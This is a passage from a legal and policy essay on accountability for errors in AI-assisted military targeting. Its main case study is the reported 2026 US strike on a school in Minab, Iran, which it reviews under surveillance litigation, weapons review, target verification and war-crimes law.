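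Plaintiffs who get past standing may still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Wikimedia Foundation challenged the NSA's interception of internet traffic, but an appeals court ended the case in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not displace the privilege. The privilege can defeat claims against suppliers too. The family of an American sailor killed by Iraqi missiles on the USS Stark in 1987 sued the makers of the ship's defences, but an appeals court dismissed the case because it could not go ahead without secret information.

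Foreign victims have also lost a way to sue American technology companies. Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement alleged that Cisco helped China build a surveillance system that officials used to find and torture them. Cisco denies this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort* (2026). The Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners sue over some breaches of international law, but White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) explains that neither it nor the Torture Victim Protection Act allows suits for aiding and abetting. Other claims may survive under state law, but the ruling makes it much harder to hold a supplier liable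 for how a foreign government uses its software.

European law makes it easier to complain without proof of surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without showing that an agency monitored them, if their own country offers no effective remedy. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal can examine secret files on a complainant's behalf, though someone who loses may learn only that the tribunal made no finding in their favour. German law generally requires intelligence agencies to notify people after certain kinds of targeted monitoring end, unless notifying them would endanger the purpose of the monitoring. A similar duty to notify people whom a model wrongly flagged would let some of them find out, but only if the agency had recorded that the flag came from a model and later proved wrong.

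## The Minab school strike, reviewed under each regime

The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a real error against which to test each of these procedures. It is an awkward test case because the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry when Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) on 26 November. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts do not fully agree.

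### How a school stayed on a target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, a new fence separated the building from the base and three public entrances opened between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017.

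The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

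Old imagery cannot fully explain the strike. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. But a 2018 satellite image already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. If both reports are right, the military had imagery that showed a school, and nobody who worked on the target recognised it.

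Central Command officers reportedly built the target coordinates from the DIA's entry. The commanders who approved the strikes may have been warned. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

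### The attack and the number of dead

The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the morning of the strike from video, satellite images and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Some parents were still on their way when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

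AP could not verify how many missiles hit the school. Just Security reports that three did, and Erfan reports two. The number matters legally because, according to Just Security, the principal moved the children to a prayer room after the first missile, and the second hit that room. If so, someone might have had a chance to stop the later missiles, unless the military had programmed them all in advance. Outsiders cannot settle this without the launch records.

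Munitions experts matched fragments from the site to the Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to two unnamed officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but also suggested that images of the fragments could be AI-generated.

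| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| O'Connor | 156 | 120 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Most |
| The Intercept | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The count by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, is the most reliable because its researchers identified 157 victims, including 26 school staff and five parents. The group estimates that between 95 and 111 people were injured. AP reports that Iranian state media soon gave 168 as the total number of dead, so the claim that 168 children died may come from mistaking that total for the number of children. Independent checks were difficult because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, kept most foreign journalists out and published no list of names.

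### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whose name it has not released. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. On 19 May, Central Command's chief said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an unnamed official told CNN that the inquiry was delayed because the failures needed further examination, as they went back years and may have involved several layers of the process.

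That explanation became less convincing in October. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article on the small site Crust News that relayed Bloomberg's reporting. After the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

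In a standard military assessment, analysts first establish whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. A later review, usually done by the DIA, covers all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered that review for Minab by early July, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved had told investigators, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from those accounts.

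Congress has pressed for answers without much success. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth to what extent the military had used AI in its strikes and whether it would investigate Minab as a war crime. About two dozen Democratic senators later demanded an unclassified account. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further calls for the findings on 13 July. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information.

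### What part AI played

Early accounts mostly cleared the software. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools caused the error. The report said that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Just Security says officials considered an AI error unlikely. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. They said the base was a fixed site of the kind planners choose long in advance, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

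In September, officials involved in the unreleased review gave Bloomberg a different emphasis, listing overreliance on AI as a cause alongside old intelligence and staff cuts, according to Erfan. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

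These accounts are consistent if the error lay in what people expected the software to do. Nobody has published evidence that a model chose the school or misread a picture of it, so the newsletter's headline, in which the Pentagon blames AI, goes too far. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but not that the school was one of them. Software may still have made the old entry look more reliable than it was. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven carried the DIA's classification into the strike package with "a false aura of analytical confidence".

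CNN's report of ignored warnings seems to contradict Bloomberg's report that Maven flagged nothing. Both could be true if Maven displayed warnings that the data was old, but staff expected it to flag data that was wrong. Commanders in a hurry can easily dismiss an age warning that appears on many files, but they would have found it much harder to dismiss a message that the building had a playground.

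The evidence is strongest for a failure of data, because an unnamed official gave AP the same account of the analyst that the Los Angeles Times had reported. The evidence for a failure of human checking comes mainly from CNN's three sources. The case against the software is the weakest, since it is unclear whether anyone had ever asked Maven to compare an entry with other evidence. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly before a strike could send a site for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images for changes, but nobody has established whether they did so for Minab. Reviewers may therefore have had access to a tool that could have found the school, but only if they already suspected a problem.

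Palantir later added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that investigators had identified, though the change does not show that Palantir was at fault. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's new focus on civilian protection. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

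### Weapons review and the Pentagon's AI rules

American weapons review covers the Tomahawk but not Maven, the DIA database or the choice of coordinates for a particular strike.

A state that followed the broader reading of Article 36 would review Maven, and its reviewers would ask what the platform does with an old or contradicted entry. They could test this by loading entries for 50 former military buildings that had become schools or clinics and counting how many it flagged. The test would not have found the school in Minab, but if Maven had flagged none of the 50, commanders would have known before the war that it did not make the check some of their staff were counting on. The review might still have missed the database where the error began, which McClelland's test would exclude.

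Reviewers could also have required a new image for any entry older than, say, two years. CNN's sources say commanders ignored similar warnings, so this requirement would have worked only if the software blocked a nomination until someone recorded a new check.

Directive 3000.09 did not apply, since Maven was not part of the missile. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles did apply, including one that staff should understand the technology they use. The reported misunderstanding about what Maven would flag suggests that some staff did not understand it. Training could easily have corrected this, but the principles did not require anyone to show, before the campaign began, that the misunderstanding had been corrected.

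### The check on the target itself

The duty to verify targets applied in full, and verification had the best chance of preventing the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security says such a failure would itself be a violation, separate from any breach of the rule against attacking civilian objects. It stresses that the site was a fixed installation that American planners could observe, and that its civilian use was visible in unclassified images.

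The planners could have rechecked the site before the order for an extensive assault, which came only in the last days of February, because the school had occupied the building for about a decade. This weakens the commanders' best defence, which is lack of time. If a fresh look at a site takes 30 minutes, checking the roughly 1,000 sites struck on the first day would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. That is little work compared with preparing a war, and even a review limited to sites with old data would have included Minab. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

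Vetting the target was optional, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab target.

Military lawyers review Central Command's target list. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have exposed the error, because the file would have described a naval base. This is too pessimistic if the adviser asked how old the newest image was, since the platform already contained that information, according to CNN. The adviser could then have recommended getting a new image before approval, although the commander could have refused. No public account records what the lawyers asked.

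Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school used in that way can lose its protection, but this cannot explain the decision to strike the school in Minab, because the people who developed the target reportedly did not know the building was a school.

### The civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had a programme meant to find this kind of mistake. Its 2022 plan called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks more closely before an attack. Allam (2026) reported in ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Erfan, the department cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

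Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. He is one of the few people with inside knowledge to speak about Minab under his own name. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year.

It is less clear that the programme would have saved this school. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, years before the cuts, and Bryant said it was well known during his time at the Pentagon that the no-strike list was out of date. A team of ten at Central Command would have had 100 targets each on the first day. The team might have done better to concentrate on buildings at the edges of military compounds, where a change of use is easy to miss, or on correcting the list well before the war. The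 cuts removed a second group of people who might have looked at the site, shortly before the number of targets rose sharply.

### Intelligence oversight and audits

The error began with an intelligence agency, but most American intelligence oversight would not have applied to it. Those rules mainly protect US persons, and an outdated entry about a building in Iran involves no search of an American's messages. The surveillance court had no role either. The congressional intelligence committees could have asked why the DIA's databases were not connected, and after the strike they had a strong claim to a full account of what looks like a significant intelligence failure. They could also use their power over budgets to make funding for new targeting software conditional on repairing the databases that feed it.

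Auditors came closest to identifying the underlying problem. In 2020, six years before the strike, GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database system. According to The Decoder, however, at least two intelligence databases still had no link to that system. The inspectors general's evaluation of Maven was probably too narrow to reveal that a correct observation was missing from a DIA database.

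A random audit of the sites struck in Iran could still establish whether Minab was an isolated mistake. If commanders ignored warnings about many targets, as CNN's sources suggest, other buildings may have been wrongly listed as targets, and an inquiry into one school would not find them.

### Responsibility after the strike

Customary law and US military rules both required the United States to investigate. Just Security points out that a credible allegation is enough to trigger this duty. The command inquiry probably meets the duty in form, but UN officials have called for an independent investigation, and the long delay strengthens their case.

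A war-crimes conviction under the Rome Statute looks unlikely on the known facts because the people who developed the target seem to have thought it was a naval base. Just Security also doubts that command responsibility would apply, and a case on that basis would probably fail anyway because no subordinate appears to have committed a crime.

Erfan reports that the United Nations considers the strike likely to meet the legal definition of a war crime. That view would be easier to defend under the Yugoslavia tribunal's recklessness standard, because a commander who knew the data was years old and approved the strike anyway would have knowingly taken a risk. But a general warning about old data is weaker proof than a warning that this particular building might be a school, and no report so far describes a warning about the building.

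Dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge. As Just Security explains, prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through negligence. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The charge fits an officer who overrode an alert much better than it fits the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it. It would be hard to bring against anyone for the missing link between the databases, which several offices had left unfixed for years.

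Relatives have turned to the courts in Iran, and *‘They never came home’* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports a first civil hearing in Tehran. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) adds that the government has submitted evidence to courts abroad. American judges would probably apply the combat exception that defeated the Flight 655 families, and European courts generally cannot hear claims against a foreign state over the conduct of its armed forces. The Tehran case is also a weak source of evidence, because families told AP's contacts that they feared retribution for speaking out, and Amnesty International accused the authorities of using their suffering for propaganda.

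The United States could pay the families without a court order, as it did when it settled the Flight 655 case. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, has called on the administration to make amends if the United States was responsible. Trump has said he does not expect anyone will ever be able to establish what happened.
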